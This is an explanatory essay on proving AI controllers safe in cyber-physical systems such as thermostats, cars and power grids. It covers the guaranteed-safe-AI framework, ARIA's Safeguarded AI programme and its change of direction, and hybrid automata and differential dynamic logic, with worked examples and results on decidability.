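# Cyber-physical systems as a target for provably safe AI in critical infrastructure

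## What is a cyber-physical system, and what would it mean to prove an AI safe in one?

A cyber-physical system is one in which computation senses and acts on a physical process, so that each affects the other. Power grids, modern cars and insulin pumps are examples. *What is a Cyber-Physical System* (martint, 2017), a post on a website of the Swedish university KTH, traces the term to the United States in 2006, where it covered everything from pacemakers to the national power grid. The "cyber" comes from cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's word for the study of feedback, and has little to do with hacking.

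Feedback distinguishes cyber-physical systems from ordinary software. An auditor can judge a payroll program by comparing the numbers that go in with the numbers that come out. In a cyber-physical system, the output changes something in the world, sensors pick up the change, and the next output depends on it. The behaviour people care about, such as whether a car stops in time, therefore depends on the software and the physics together. Slides on CPS-VO, an online hub for researchers in the field, go further and define a cyber-physical system as one so tightly integrated that nobody can identify whether a behaviour comes from computation, physical laws or both. Taken literally, that definition is too strong, since engineers do find plain software bugs in cars.

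### The parts, in a heated room

A thermostat heating a room has all the parts that the larger systems have. The *plant* is the physical process under control, here the room with its air and walls. A *sensor*, here a thermometer, measures some physical property of the plant. An *actuator*, here the heater, acts on the plant. The *controller* is the software that turns each thermometer reading into a setting for the heater. A *disturbance* is any influence on the plant that the controller does not set, such as the weather outside.

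The *state* of the plant is the set of numbers needed, together with the future inputs, to predict what the plant will do next. A simple room needs only one number, the temperature, while a large power grid needs thousands. A *trajectory* is the path of the state over time, such as the curve of the room's temperature through a January night. The *closed loop* is the controller and the plant together, each responding to the other. A heater on a timer, by contrast, runs in open loop, because it comes on from six to eight regardless of the room's temperature.

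### Critical infrastructure, and where AI enters it

Industry calls this kind of equipment operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, reports it in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure. In a bank it may control little more than the door locks and server-room cooling, but in electricity, water, gas and rail it runs the service itself. Control centres collect measurements from distant substations, pumping stations or stretches of track and send commands back, for instance to stop a train before it enters a flooded section. Failures also spread between sectors. In one NIST example, the loss of a microwave link leaves a power company unable to monitor its equipment, a large generator goes offline, and the resulting blackout affects refineries and water treatment works.

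AI can forecast, advise or control in a cyber-physical system. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives examples of all three in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with eight other US and foreign agencies. In forecasting, models predict when a machine will need repair, and vendors have begun to build models of grid frequency into their devices. Advisory systems recommend an action to an operator, who decides. In direct control, the software's output goes to the actuator without a person approving it. CISA's examples of AI at that level are small pre-trained models on local controllers that spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold equipment in a known safe state. Large language models are mostly used on the business side, where they work on exported data.

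CISA advises operators to limit direct control by AI without a human in the loop, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This cautious advice is probably right for most plants today, but a person cannot be the safeguard in the fastest control loops. Some have cycle times of milliseconds, and NIST points out that people may be unable to meet such timing requirements reliably, which is why these loops have automatic controllers. Operators therefore need another reason to trust the controller, which mathematical proof might provide.

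### The three parts of a guarantee

Most of the current discussion uses the framework from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Under this framework, a safety guarantee needs three things. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

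All three fit on half a page for the thermostat. Let T be the room temperature in degrees Celsius, w the temperature outside, and u the heater's power, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). With time in hours, a simple model of the room is

dT/dt = −0.2 (T − w) + 8u

The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, and the heater at full power adds eight degrees an hour. The model also assumes that the disturbance w always lies between −10 and 10. The specification requires that a room which starts between 18 and 22 degrees stays in that range forever. The controller gives full power at 18 degrees or below and none at 22 or above. Between those temperatures, the power falls linearly according to u = (22 − T)/4.

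We can verify this by checking the two edges of the range. At 18 degrees the heater is at full power, and even in the worst case, with −10 outside, the temperature rises at −0.2 × 28 + 8 = 2.4 degrees an hour. At 22 degrees the heater is off, and even with 10 degrees outside, the temperature changes at −0.2 × 12 = −2.4 degrees an hour, so it falls. Temperature moves continuously, so it cannot leave the range without passing through an edge, and at each edge it moves back inside. This proof covers every possible sequence of weather within the assumed limits, which no amount of testing could do.

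Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should encode how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the pessimistic side where it must simplify. In their formal version, a model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. The set covers uncertainties to which nobody can assign odds, like the weather in the proof above, and the distributions cover those with known statistics, like the failure rate of a part. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of controller and model, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permissible range.

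### Why the proof has to be about the closed loop

Much work on verifying neural networks proves something about the network by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that this literature typically states its specifications over the network's inputs and outputs. A common example is robustness, which means that similar inputs give similar outputs. The thermostat's controller has this property, since a change of a tenth of a degree in the reading changes the heater's power by at most 2.5 percentage points.

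If the heater were half as strong, the 8 in the equation would become a 4. On a night of −10 degrees, the room would cool until it settled at 10 degrees, even with the heater running at full power the whole time. The controller would be unchanged, and so exactly as robust as before. A controller that keeps the heater off permanently is even more robust, because its output never varies, but it lets the room fall to the outside temperature. Conversely, a simple switch that gives full power below 20 degrees and none above fails the robustness test badly, since 19.99 and 20.01 produce opposite outputs. Yet with the original heater, the calculation at the edges gives the same result, and the room stays in range.

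So a robust controller is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe room. Robustness may still help, for example against a noisy thermometer, and it can serve as one step in a longer proof. But the specification is about temperature, which depends on the plant as well as the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as the difference between input-output relations, which can be verified without a model of the world, and input-outcome relations, which can't.

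Work on vehicles uses the same structure. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University write a car's controller and its motion as a single program. In each cycle, the software may accelerate if the remaining distance to an obstacle meets a condition, and otherwise it brakes. The equations of motion then run for a short time under an unknown but bounded disturbance. Fulton and Platzer prove that the car never reaches the obstacle, however often this cycle repeats. The condition for accelerating cannot be specified without figures for braking force and disturbance, which belong to the plant.

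Advice to human operators is harder to fit into this scheme because the person who follows or ignores it becomes part of the loop, so the model has to include them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of actions the person might take and requiring the verifier to check every one. But if the set includes every action open to the operator, the proof can succeed only when the plant is safe whatever the AI recommends.

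### Conditional, sound, absolute, probable

Every guarantee of this kind is conditional on its model. Suppose someone leaves a window open and the room loses heat twice as fast. With −10 outside, it again settles at 10 degrees. The theorem still holds, but only for a room with the window shut. This gap between the model and the physical system, called model mismatch, is the main difficulty for the approach. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. That seems fair but limited. An explicit assumption can still be false, but people can measure a room's heat loss once they know the proof depends on it.

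They also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls as n grows. With one step a minute and an error probability of one in a million per step, it is about 59 per cent after a year.

A verifier must at least be *sound*, meaning that it never passes a closed loop that violates the specification in the model. A sound verifier may still reject safe loops, and one that rejected every loop would be sound but useless. When a verifier reports a probability of failure, soundness means that the true probability in the model is no higher than the reported one.

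Some guarantees are absolute within the model, like the thermostat's guarantee that no permitted weather takes the room out of range. Others bound a probability, for instance by showing that the chance of a cold room over a winter is at most one in a thousand. Fulton and Platzer prefer absolute guarantees unless a probabilistic one is good enough for the purpose. They see no safe argument for ignoring a disturbance that occurs only 5 per cent of the time, since it may still occur during a long drive. That is a strong argument against leaving out rare events, but an absolute guarantee needs a hard limit on the disturbance, and somebody has to choose it. If there is a small chance of −30 degrees outside, deciding whether −10 is the right limit still requires a judgement about probability.

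Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: improvised, then standardised, then randomised from templates |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failure, first from outside the system, then using its internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
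| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could follow, so people need to understand only the checker.

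Specifications and models also have scales. A hand-written limit on one tractable property, like the temperature range, is at level 3 of 7 for specifications, where level 7 would encode everything that humans might want. For models, level 0 is no model, level 1 is a black-box simulator that a machine has learned, level 3 is a causal model that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model that someone has formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5, the highest, requires safety in every possible world, without relying on a model. The paper places models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, which seems generous, because the equation for the room is a convenient approximation that nobody has derived from fundamental physics. A certificate at level 10 on the verifier's scale does not make that equation more accurate.

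### Where the idea came from

Control theory is the oldest field behind this work. Fulton and Platzer note that engineers have used differential equations to study the stability and safety of controllers for over a century. In the 1990s, computer scientists and control engineers combined these equations with the logic of programs to study hybrid systems. One model they used, the hybrid automaton, has discrete modes, each with its own differential equation. By 2018, Fulton and Platzer were extending computer-checked proofs about hybrid systems to controllers that learn by trial and error.

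The AI safety proposals came later and started from a different concern. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) addressed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. Their central argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, so people can demand proofs from an AI they do not trust and check them with little computation. They wanted software to carry a proof of its own compliance and hardware to run only such software. Critical infrastructure came up mainly as something to secure against hackers. They also expected that the powerful software in use would generally not be neural networks, which they thought too messy to verify. The 2024 framework does not require the AI to be built in any particular way.

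Omohundro had already worked towards this in a 2013 paper, and Tegmark in a 2018 talk. The wider group came together at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where Tegmark, Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell found that their research agendas were similar. Dalrymple and colleagues credit the meeting as a key cause of their paper. They also acknowledge an earlier scheme by Eric Drexler, which divides an AI system into separate parts for stating the problem, solving it and checking the solution. Dalrymple was by then at ARIA, a British public research funder, which set up a programme called Safeguarded AI around the idea.

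## Why attempt provable safety in physical control systems first?

The case for starting with cyber-physical systems rests on four premises: engineers largely understand the physics, they can define harm in terms of measurable quantities, they already have controllers to compare a new one with, and failures cost enough to justify paying for a proof. ARIA wanted its programme to show that AI with mathematical guarantees could work in at least one narrow domain worth billions of pounds. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind the programme, suggested balancing electricity grids as one candidate, along with supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

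### The four premises

The equations governing power lines and braking cars are old and well tested. An engineer still has to measure the resistance of a particular line or the grip of a particular tyre, but doesn't have to discover the form of the equations. A national grid is hard to model mostly because it has thousands of lines and generators, and more computing power helps with that. Models are less reliable in medicine. Physiologists have usable equations for how insulin lowers blood glucose, but the numbers in them differ between patients, and for the same patient between a day at a desk and a day of hiking. Models are least reliable when the controlled system includes people making choices, such as a pedestrian deciding whether to cross.

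Harm is also easier to define in physical systems. British grid engineers try to hold the frequency close to 50 hertz, and a large enough drop cuts customers off. A car has collided when its distance to something else reaches zero. Doctors generally treat blood glucose below about 3.9 millimoles per litre as too low. In each case an instrument can measure or estimate the quantity, and the specification can be a single inequality.

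Dalrymple also gives an example of a specification that refers to harm directly. It requires the probability that the AI controller's operation harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing to be below one in 10,000. This sensibly excludes harm from background risks, such as a lightning strike on a power grid. But doing nothing is a poor comparison for a machine that people depend on. A patient with type 1 diabetes would come to harm if their pump delivered no insulin, so the specification would not count an overdose to that patient as harm. Comparing the AI with the pump that the patient already uses would fix this.

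Existing controllers also provide a baseline for judging whether a safe design is useful. A grid controller that disconnects every customer never overloads a line, but it is useless. Dalrymple therefore wanted a learned controller that had a proved bound on its risk and also beat uncertified controllers, both in ordinary performance and in resilience to adverse events.

Cost is one reason to start with infrastructure, because proofs have been very expensive. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, puts the verification of seL4, the small core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day. Few companies would pay this for a shopping website, where a bug means some lost orders and a quick repair. A grid operator might, since a single large blackout can cost far more than the proof and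 the same controller may run for decades. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, though, cost stops being a reason to start with infrastructure, because people could afford proofs for ordinary software too.

### Why a chatbot is a worse place to start

A general chatbot mainly fails to meet the premise about known physics. Its output is text, and any harm usually comes from what a reader does with it. Instructions for handling a toxic chemical may help a laboratory technician or a poisoner, and there is no agreed model for predicting how likely each outcome is or what its consequences would be. Without such a model, nobody can state the theorem that a verifier would have to prove.

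Developers test chatbots instead of proving them safe. In an evaluation, they put a fixed set of questions to the model, sample its answers and estimate how often it behaves unsafely. Dalrymple objects that an evaluation can reveal problems, but finding none provides very little evidence about questions outside the set. Users also build programs that repeatedly call a model and feed its answers back to it, which multiplies the situations that testers would have to cover. In red-teaming, skilled people search inventively for the worst behaviour they can provoke, but they are expensive and can't try everything.

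Dalrymple prefers a bound on the probability of an unsafe trajectory that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family. That requires a mathematical description of the environment where the AI will operate, which engineers can write for a substation but not for everyone on the internet. But his criticism of testing also applies to substations, where it can be quantified.

### How much testing would be enough?

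Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each hour of operation, independently of other hours. The chance that it gets through n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, the testers need a run so long that a controller this bad would survive it at most 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

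By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, or four months. Aviation regulators commonly expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

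Testing many copies at once helps, but rarely enough. A hundred controllers running for a year without a failure would support an upper bound of about 3.4 failures per million hours, which is about 3,400 times too weak. A million cars driving day and night could collect 3 billion hours in 125 days, but by then the public would already have borne the risk that the test was supposed to rule out, and a software update would in principle restart the count. The arithmetic also assumes that test conditions resemble those in service, so driving in California would not show how a car handles a Norwegian winter.

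Simulation makes testing faster, but simulated results depend on the accuracy of a model, just as proofs do. A proof has the advantage of covering every case in the model, including rare combinations that random testing would miss. When the software changes, engineers can also rerun the proof without repeating the measurements behind the model, such as maximum braking force.

A proof alone still doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Someone has to show that the real brakes stay within the limits the proof assumes, and finite testing can't show that they do so in all but one hour in a billion. The proof moves the statistical problem from the whole system to a list of assumptions, which people can often test one at a time. This is a large improvement, but a claimed failure probability of one in a billion deserves suspicion unless the evidence for the model is equally strong.

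### ARIA's seven criteria

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for applications from August of that year, has seven criteria for a good first domain:

- **Scalable.** The problem comes in a range of sizes, from simple to complex, so that researchers can see how far a method gets.
- **Known in principle.** Scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should lie in the number of moving parts.
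- **Predictable in principle.** Small differences at the start do not swamp the forecast.
- **Need for trust.** Unreliability is what now keeps AI out of the domain.
- **Bias handled.** The data are free of systematic bias, or there is no reason to expect language models to bring it in, or the applicants have a plan to prevent it.
- **Large value.** Full success would be worth billions of pounds in total. Dalrymple's thesis had put the threshold at hundreds of millions a year.
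- **Existing baseline.** People already handle large cases somehow, even if roughly or at high cost.

The ratings below are an editorial judgement and not ARIA's. "Medical devices" here means mainly automated insulin pumps.

| Criterion | Power grids | Vehicles | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable | Strong: from two generators to a country | Medium: traffic adds new kinds of situation as well as more cars | Weak: one patient at a time |
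| Known in principle | Strong for the network, medium for demand | Strong for the car, weak for other road users | Medium: the equations exist, but patients vary |
| Predictable in principle | Strong over seconds, medium during a spreading blackout | Strong for a second or two | Medium: meals and exercise intervene |
| Need for trust | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Bias handled | Strong for physical control | Medium: cameras may detect some people less well | Medium: trials may under-represent some groups |
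| Large value | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| Existing baseline | Strong: automatic controls and human operators | Strong: human drivers and driver assistance | Strong: pumps already in use |

Power grids meet the criteria best, but none of the criteria covers what happens when the controller has to stop operating. Grids look worse than cars or insulin pumps in that situation. A car can usually brake to a halt and a pump can stop delivering insulin for a while, but shutting down a grid causes the blackout the controller is meant to prevent.

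ARIA's list of areas under consideration did not strictly follow its criteria. It included weather prediction, the textbook example of sensitivity to initial conditions; research planning, which has no settled science; and personalised school curricula. The premises about physics and measurable harm do little to justify including these areas, so the programme's scope was always wider than the argument for physical control supports.

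### What ARIA did with the programme

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and divided it into three strands. The first would build a language for models, specifications and proofs. The second would use machine learning to help write the models and train controllers that a verifier could check. The third, on applications, would put the results to use. ARIA hoped that an operator would be running such a system by 2028.

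For the first phase of applications, ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams, with work running to the end of March 2026. The teams were to study what users needed, write models and specifications by hand, and prepare test problems. In a second phase, two to four teams would build a working system, sharing a budget listed as £8.2 million in one part of the call and £8.4 million in another. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts the number of first-phase teams at nine. An ARIA announcement reproduced in *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* lists the drug company AstraZeneca and the universities of Birmingham and York among the participants.

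ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. It had planned to award the strand as a single £18 million grant, with applications due on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's November interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. Commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. His new idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

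ARIA then cancelled the second phase of physical applications, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extending a few. The page details one project, in which a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and is now working with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but a supply chain is very different from a controller acting on a generator.

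Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director by May 2026, puts cybersecurity first in that month's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, and leaves physical control until the tools mature. ARIA had already decided to put the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof instead of machine learning. Ammann left open whether ARIA would invite more applications in 2027, the programme's last year. ARIA's £20 million cybersecurity call, which ran until 1 July, offered more than twice what it had planned for the second phase of physical applications. A rolling call has followed. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million per team and a next deadline of 31 October 2026.

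ARIA's stated reasons concern urgency. AI is making cyberattacks easier, and Dalrymple argued that researchers get results faster in software than in physical industries. ARIA had also hoped that dangerous general-purpose models might not become openly available, but concluded that this hope had failed. These reasons don't show that proofs about physical systems are infeasible, but they don't support the approach either, because the phase in which teams would have built working controllers never began.

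### Was software the easier case all along?

ARIA acknowledged in its 2024 call for applications that verified software was "highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper workflow", in which a system called a gatekeeper lets an AI act only within proved limits. ARIA left software out because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission was to change what people thought possible. That is a reasonable policy for a research funder, but it justifies funding physical control for its novelty without showing that it is the easiest place to succeed.

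Software is easier to verify than a physical system because its model takes little work to build. A compression program is correct if decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, and that condition doesn't involve physics. The proof does depend on the processor, but engineers design processors to follow a written specification, whereas a patient's metabolism wasn't designed to follow one.

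The best-known demonstration is HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017, led in its early years by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive. Its teams built formally verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter, and Ammann reports that expert attackers could not break it. The verified components included seL4, which keeps programs on the same computer from interfering with one another. The attacks were a valuable check because attackers look for whatever the proof has left out. However, failed attacks test only what the attackers tried, and Ammann describes formal methods as a specialist's tool that has not become standard in industry.

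HACMS also illustrates a limit of software proofs. A helicopter running code that no attacker can alter can still fly into a hillside if the code correctly implements a bad control rule. Ruling that out requires a proof about the closed loop. So physical systems are among the easiest places to prove something about harm in the physical world, but they are not the easiest place for provable safety in general.

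### Would success carry over to general AI?

Dalrymple claimed in his 2024 thesis that success in all three strands would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". He expected the same method to spread to many domains, rather than a grid controller to grow into a general AI. He expected AI to help experts write models that fit together. An epidemic model, for instance, could feed into a grid model, because a lockdown changes electricity demand.

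The rest of Dalrymple's argument is about incentives. Governments and companies would agree to use the most capable AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Those systems would eventually defend people against rogue AIs well enough that restrictions could be safely loosened. He thinks the agreement could hold if this took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems meanwhile delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. Under his assumptions, no party would gain by breaking away, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

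One objection is that ARIA's criteria favour domains with settled science, good measurements and an existing controller, all of which general AI lacks. A method that works in those domains has not been tested on what makes a chatbot hard to prove safe, which is that no one has a model of what people do with its answers. Dalrymple would reply that AI can help to build far richer models than people have so far. It may, but people must still audit those models, and a model of an epidemic already depends on how millions of people will behave.

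I think the most serious problem for the transfer claim is that a general AI agent can take many more kinds of action than a physical controller. A grid controller can change the output of certain generators and little else, so a model can cover everything it does. A general agent can write programs, send messages and persuade people, and a model would have to include the effects of all these actions. Engineers can make a proof feasible by removing those abilities, but the result is a narrow system again.

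ARIA's account has since weakened the argument about incentives. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and she now aims to make society more resilient instead. Much less has to carry over from physical control systems to meet that goal. If a proved limit prevents a substation from accepting dangerous commands, it protects against a general AI as well as a narrow one, provided that the model behind the proof is right and the attacker cannot get around the software. Such a limit protects only the systems fitted with it.

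## How are software and physics written as one mathematical model?

A proof about a closed loop needs a single mathematical model that contains both the controller and the plant. Physical quantities mostly change smoothly, and engineers describe them with differential equations, whereas a program's variables jump from one value to the next. Several modelling languages can describe both kinds of change. In general, the more a language can express, the less a computer can work out about models written in it.

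### Differential equations and clocks

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes. For a car on a straight road with position p, velocity v and acceleration a, the equations are

p′ = v, v′ = a

where the prime means the rate of change over time. In KeYmaera, a program for proving things about such models, a quantity stays constant unless the model says how it changes, as Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) explain in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*. So the acceleration here is constant. A smooth controller also fits into the equations. Cruise control that aims for speed s might set v′ = K(s − v), which accelerates harder the further the car is below s.

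With constant acceleration, a formula gives the car's position at every moment. Most nonlinear equations have no such formula, so computers either approximate the solution in small steps or calculate a region that must contain it. But smooth equations alone can't describe a controller that runs ten times a second, checks a condition and switches from one rule to another.

Timed automata can describe the switching, but the only physics they include is the passage of time. A timed automaton has a finite set of modes and some clocks, which all run at the same speed. Transitions between modes can depend on the clocks' values and can reset clocks to zero. This is enough to model a simple pacemaker that sends a pulse if a second passes without a heartbeat.

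The usual question about such a model is *reachability*, whether it can ever get from its starting states to a given set of states. Showing that it can't reach the unsafe states proves the system safe. For timed automata with whole-number conditions, an algorithm can always decide reachability, even though a clock has infinitely many possible readings. Two sets of clock readings behave alike if they agree on the whole seconds and on which clock will reach its next whole second first. Above the largest number in the model, a clock's exact reading doesn't matter, so the algorithm has only finitely many cases to check.

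An algorithm can still answer the question when the conditions use fractions, because a smaller unit of time turns them into whole numbers. But no unit makes both 1 and √2 whole, and *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) proves that no algorithm can answer the question for every timed automaton whose conditions use those two numbers.

### A braking car as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton keeps the modes and arrows and allows any differential equation inside a mode. In Platzer's (2011) definition in *Logic and Compositional Verification of Hybrid Systems*, each mode has a *flow*, which is its differential equation, and a condition, often called the *mode invariant*, that must hold for as long as the model stays in the mode. Each arrow has a *guard*, which is the condition under which the model may follow it, and a *reset*, which gives some variables new values when it does.

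Suppose a car at position p is moving at speed v toward a fixed obstacle at position m. The car can accelerate at up to A or brake at b, and its controller makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. A clock c measures the time since the last decision. The controller may choose its own acceleration only if some condition on position and speed holds. Working out that condition is part of the safety proof, so for now it is written OK(p, v).

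The automaton has three modes, with an arrow from every mode to every mode, including itself. The guard and the reset depend only on which mode the car is entering:

| Mode | Flow | Mode invariant | Guard on entering | Reset on entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | p′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 | v ≥ 0 and c ≤ ε | OK(p, v) | a := any value from −b to A; c := 0 |
| Brake | p′ = v, v′ = −b, c′ = 1 | v ≥ 0 and c ≤ ε | none | c := 0 |
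| Stopped | p′ = 0, v′ = 0, c′ = 1 | v = 0 and c ≤ ε | v = 0 | c := 0 |

The condition c ≤ ε forces the controller to make a decision before the clock passes ε. The controller can also decide earlier, so a proof about this model also covers a controller that runs at irregular intervals. In the model, the decision itself takes no time. If the car's computer needs 50 milliseconds to compute it, the modeller has to add that delay explicitly.

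The model needs the Stopped mode to handle a braking car that reaches zero speed. Any further braking would make the speed negative, which the invariant of the braking mode forbids. Without the Stopped mode, if OK(p, v) is false at that point, time in the model can't advance, so there are no later moments at which a safety violation could occur.

A mode invariant is therefore an assumption that the modeller builds in. The word "invariant" on its own means a condition that stays true of the system once it is true, and someone has to prove that it does.

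### The same car as a hybrid program

A hybrid program writes the same behaviour as text, in a small programming language that has differential equations as one of its instructions:

```
( ( ?OK(p, v); a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)
    ∪  a := −b
    ∪  ?(v = 0); a := 0 );
  c := 0;
  { p′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ c ≤ ε }
)*
```

A semicolon means "then", and ∪ means "or", with either choice possible. A question mark is a test, which ends the run if its condition is false. The instruction a := * gives the acceleration any value, and the test after it discards values the car can't produce. The braces hold the equations of motion, followed by the conditions under which they may run. The star at the end repeats everything any number of times. Platzer shows how to turn a hybrid automaton into a hybrid program by adding a variable that records the current mode.

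The logic for making claims about hybrid programs is called differential dynamic logic, or dL. If α is a program and φ a condition, [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that it holds after at least one. With "car" standing for the program above, the safety claim is

Start → [car] p < m

or in words, if the car begins in a state that satisfies Start, no run brings it to the obstacle. Since a run may stop at any moment, this covers the whole journey. Start can't be empty because, as *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) points out, no controller can guarantee safety from a state that is already unsafe. It must also exclude a car doing 20 metres a second one metre from the wall, which hasn't crashed yet but will.

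The instruction a := * makes this approach useful for AI because it doesn't specify how the controller picks an acceleration. A proof therefore covers every method of picking one that respects the tests. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving*, the safety proof likewise doesn't depend on how engineers build the part that does the normal driving. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies hybrid programs to a car controlled by a neural network, and *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies them to part of Autoware, an open-source driving system.

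A badly chosen test can also make a safety claim true when the real system is unsafe. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) explains that a hybrid program may have one run, many runs or none. If α has no runs, [α]φ is automatically true. Similarly, adding the test ?(p < m) after the equations of motion discards every run that ends in a crash, so the safety claim becomes true whatever the controller does. Quesel and colleagues advise modellers to let a test fail only where the real system couldn't have gone. A proof checker can't enforce this advice because following it requires knowledge of the real car.

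### What can a computer decide?

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) identifies where reachability stops being decidable. It studies rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed range. In the paper's example, the water in a tank falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second when a valve is in one position, and rises by 1 to 3 when it is in the other.

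They proved that reachability is decidable for these automata under two restrictions. The model must never compare two variables that change at different rates, and it must give a variable a new value whenever that variable's range of rates changes. Their algorithm translates a model with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows polynomially with the size of the model, but the time can grow exponentially.

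If the modeller drops either restriction, reachability becomes undecidable, so it is undecidable for hybrid automata in general. Reachability is undecidable even for a timed automaton with one added stopwatch, which is a clock that can pause.

The proof uses clocks to simulate a machine with two counters, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such a machine can run any program, and no algorithm can determine in general whether it will halt. Henzinger and colleagues store the count u as a clock reading of 2^(1−u), so counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become readings of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Adding one to the count means halving the reading, which they show how to do with a stopwatch. An algorithm for reachability could therefore determine whether the machine halts, so no such algorithm can exist.

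A count of 100 would need a clock accurate to 2^(−99) seconds, which seems unrealistic, but Henzinger and Raskin (2000) showed that the problem remains even in models that ignore such tiny differences.

Despite the theorem, a program can settle many individual cases. *Reachability analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Mitra, concludes that automatic verification of safety is impossible for rectangular automata, but this is true only of the class as a whole. The standard procedure computes all states that the model can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. It stops if it finds an unsafe state or if a step adds no new states. Otherwise it runs forever, and the user can't tell whether an answer is about to arrive. Henzinger and colleagues report that the tool HyTech had used this procedure successfully on practical examples.

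The braking car lies outside the decidable class because its position changes at a rate that depends on another variable, its speed, and because OK(p, v) will have to compare the two. An engineer could split the speed into bands and assume that when the speed is between 10 and 12 metres a second, the position grows at some rate in that same range. The resulting rectangular automaton includes every behaviour of the original model, so a proof that the automaton is safe also applies to the original. But the range of rates changes from band to band while the position keeps its value, which breaks the second restriction. HyTech's procedure might still finish, but this isn't guaranteed.

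Hybrid programs are no easier to verify. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, cites a theorem that dL is decidable relative to an oracle for differential equations, meaning that an algorithm could decide whether any dL formula is true if it had the answer to every question about differential equations. No such oracle exists, so Fulton and Platzer say that developers have to combine manual proof work with automation that often succeeds but may not. The manual part is small for a car with simple equations of motion, but it could be most of the work for a large grid.

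### Ranges and probabilities

So far, the model has represented all uncertainty as ranges. The car may decide at any time up to ε, and its acceleration may be anything from −b to A, but the model doesn't include how likely each value is. Some uncertainty is instead described by probabilities, such as how often a camera fails to detect an obstacle.

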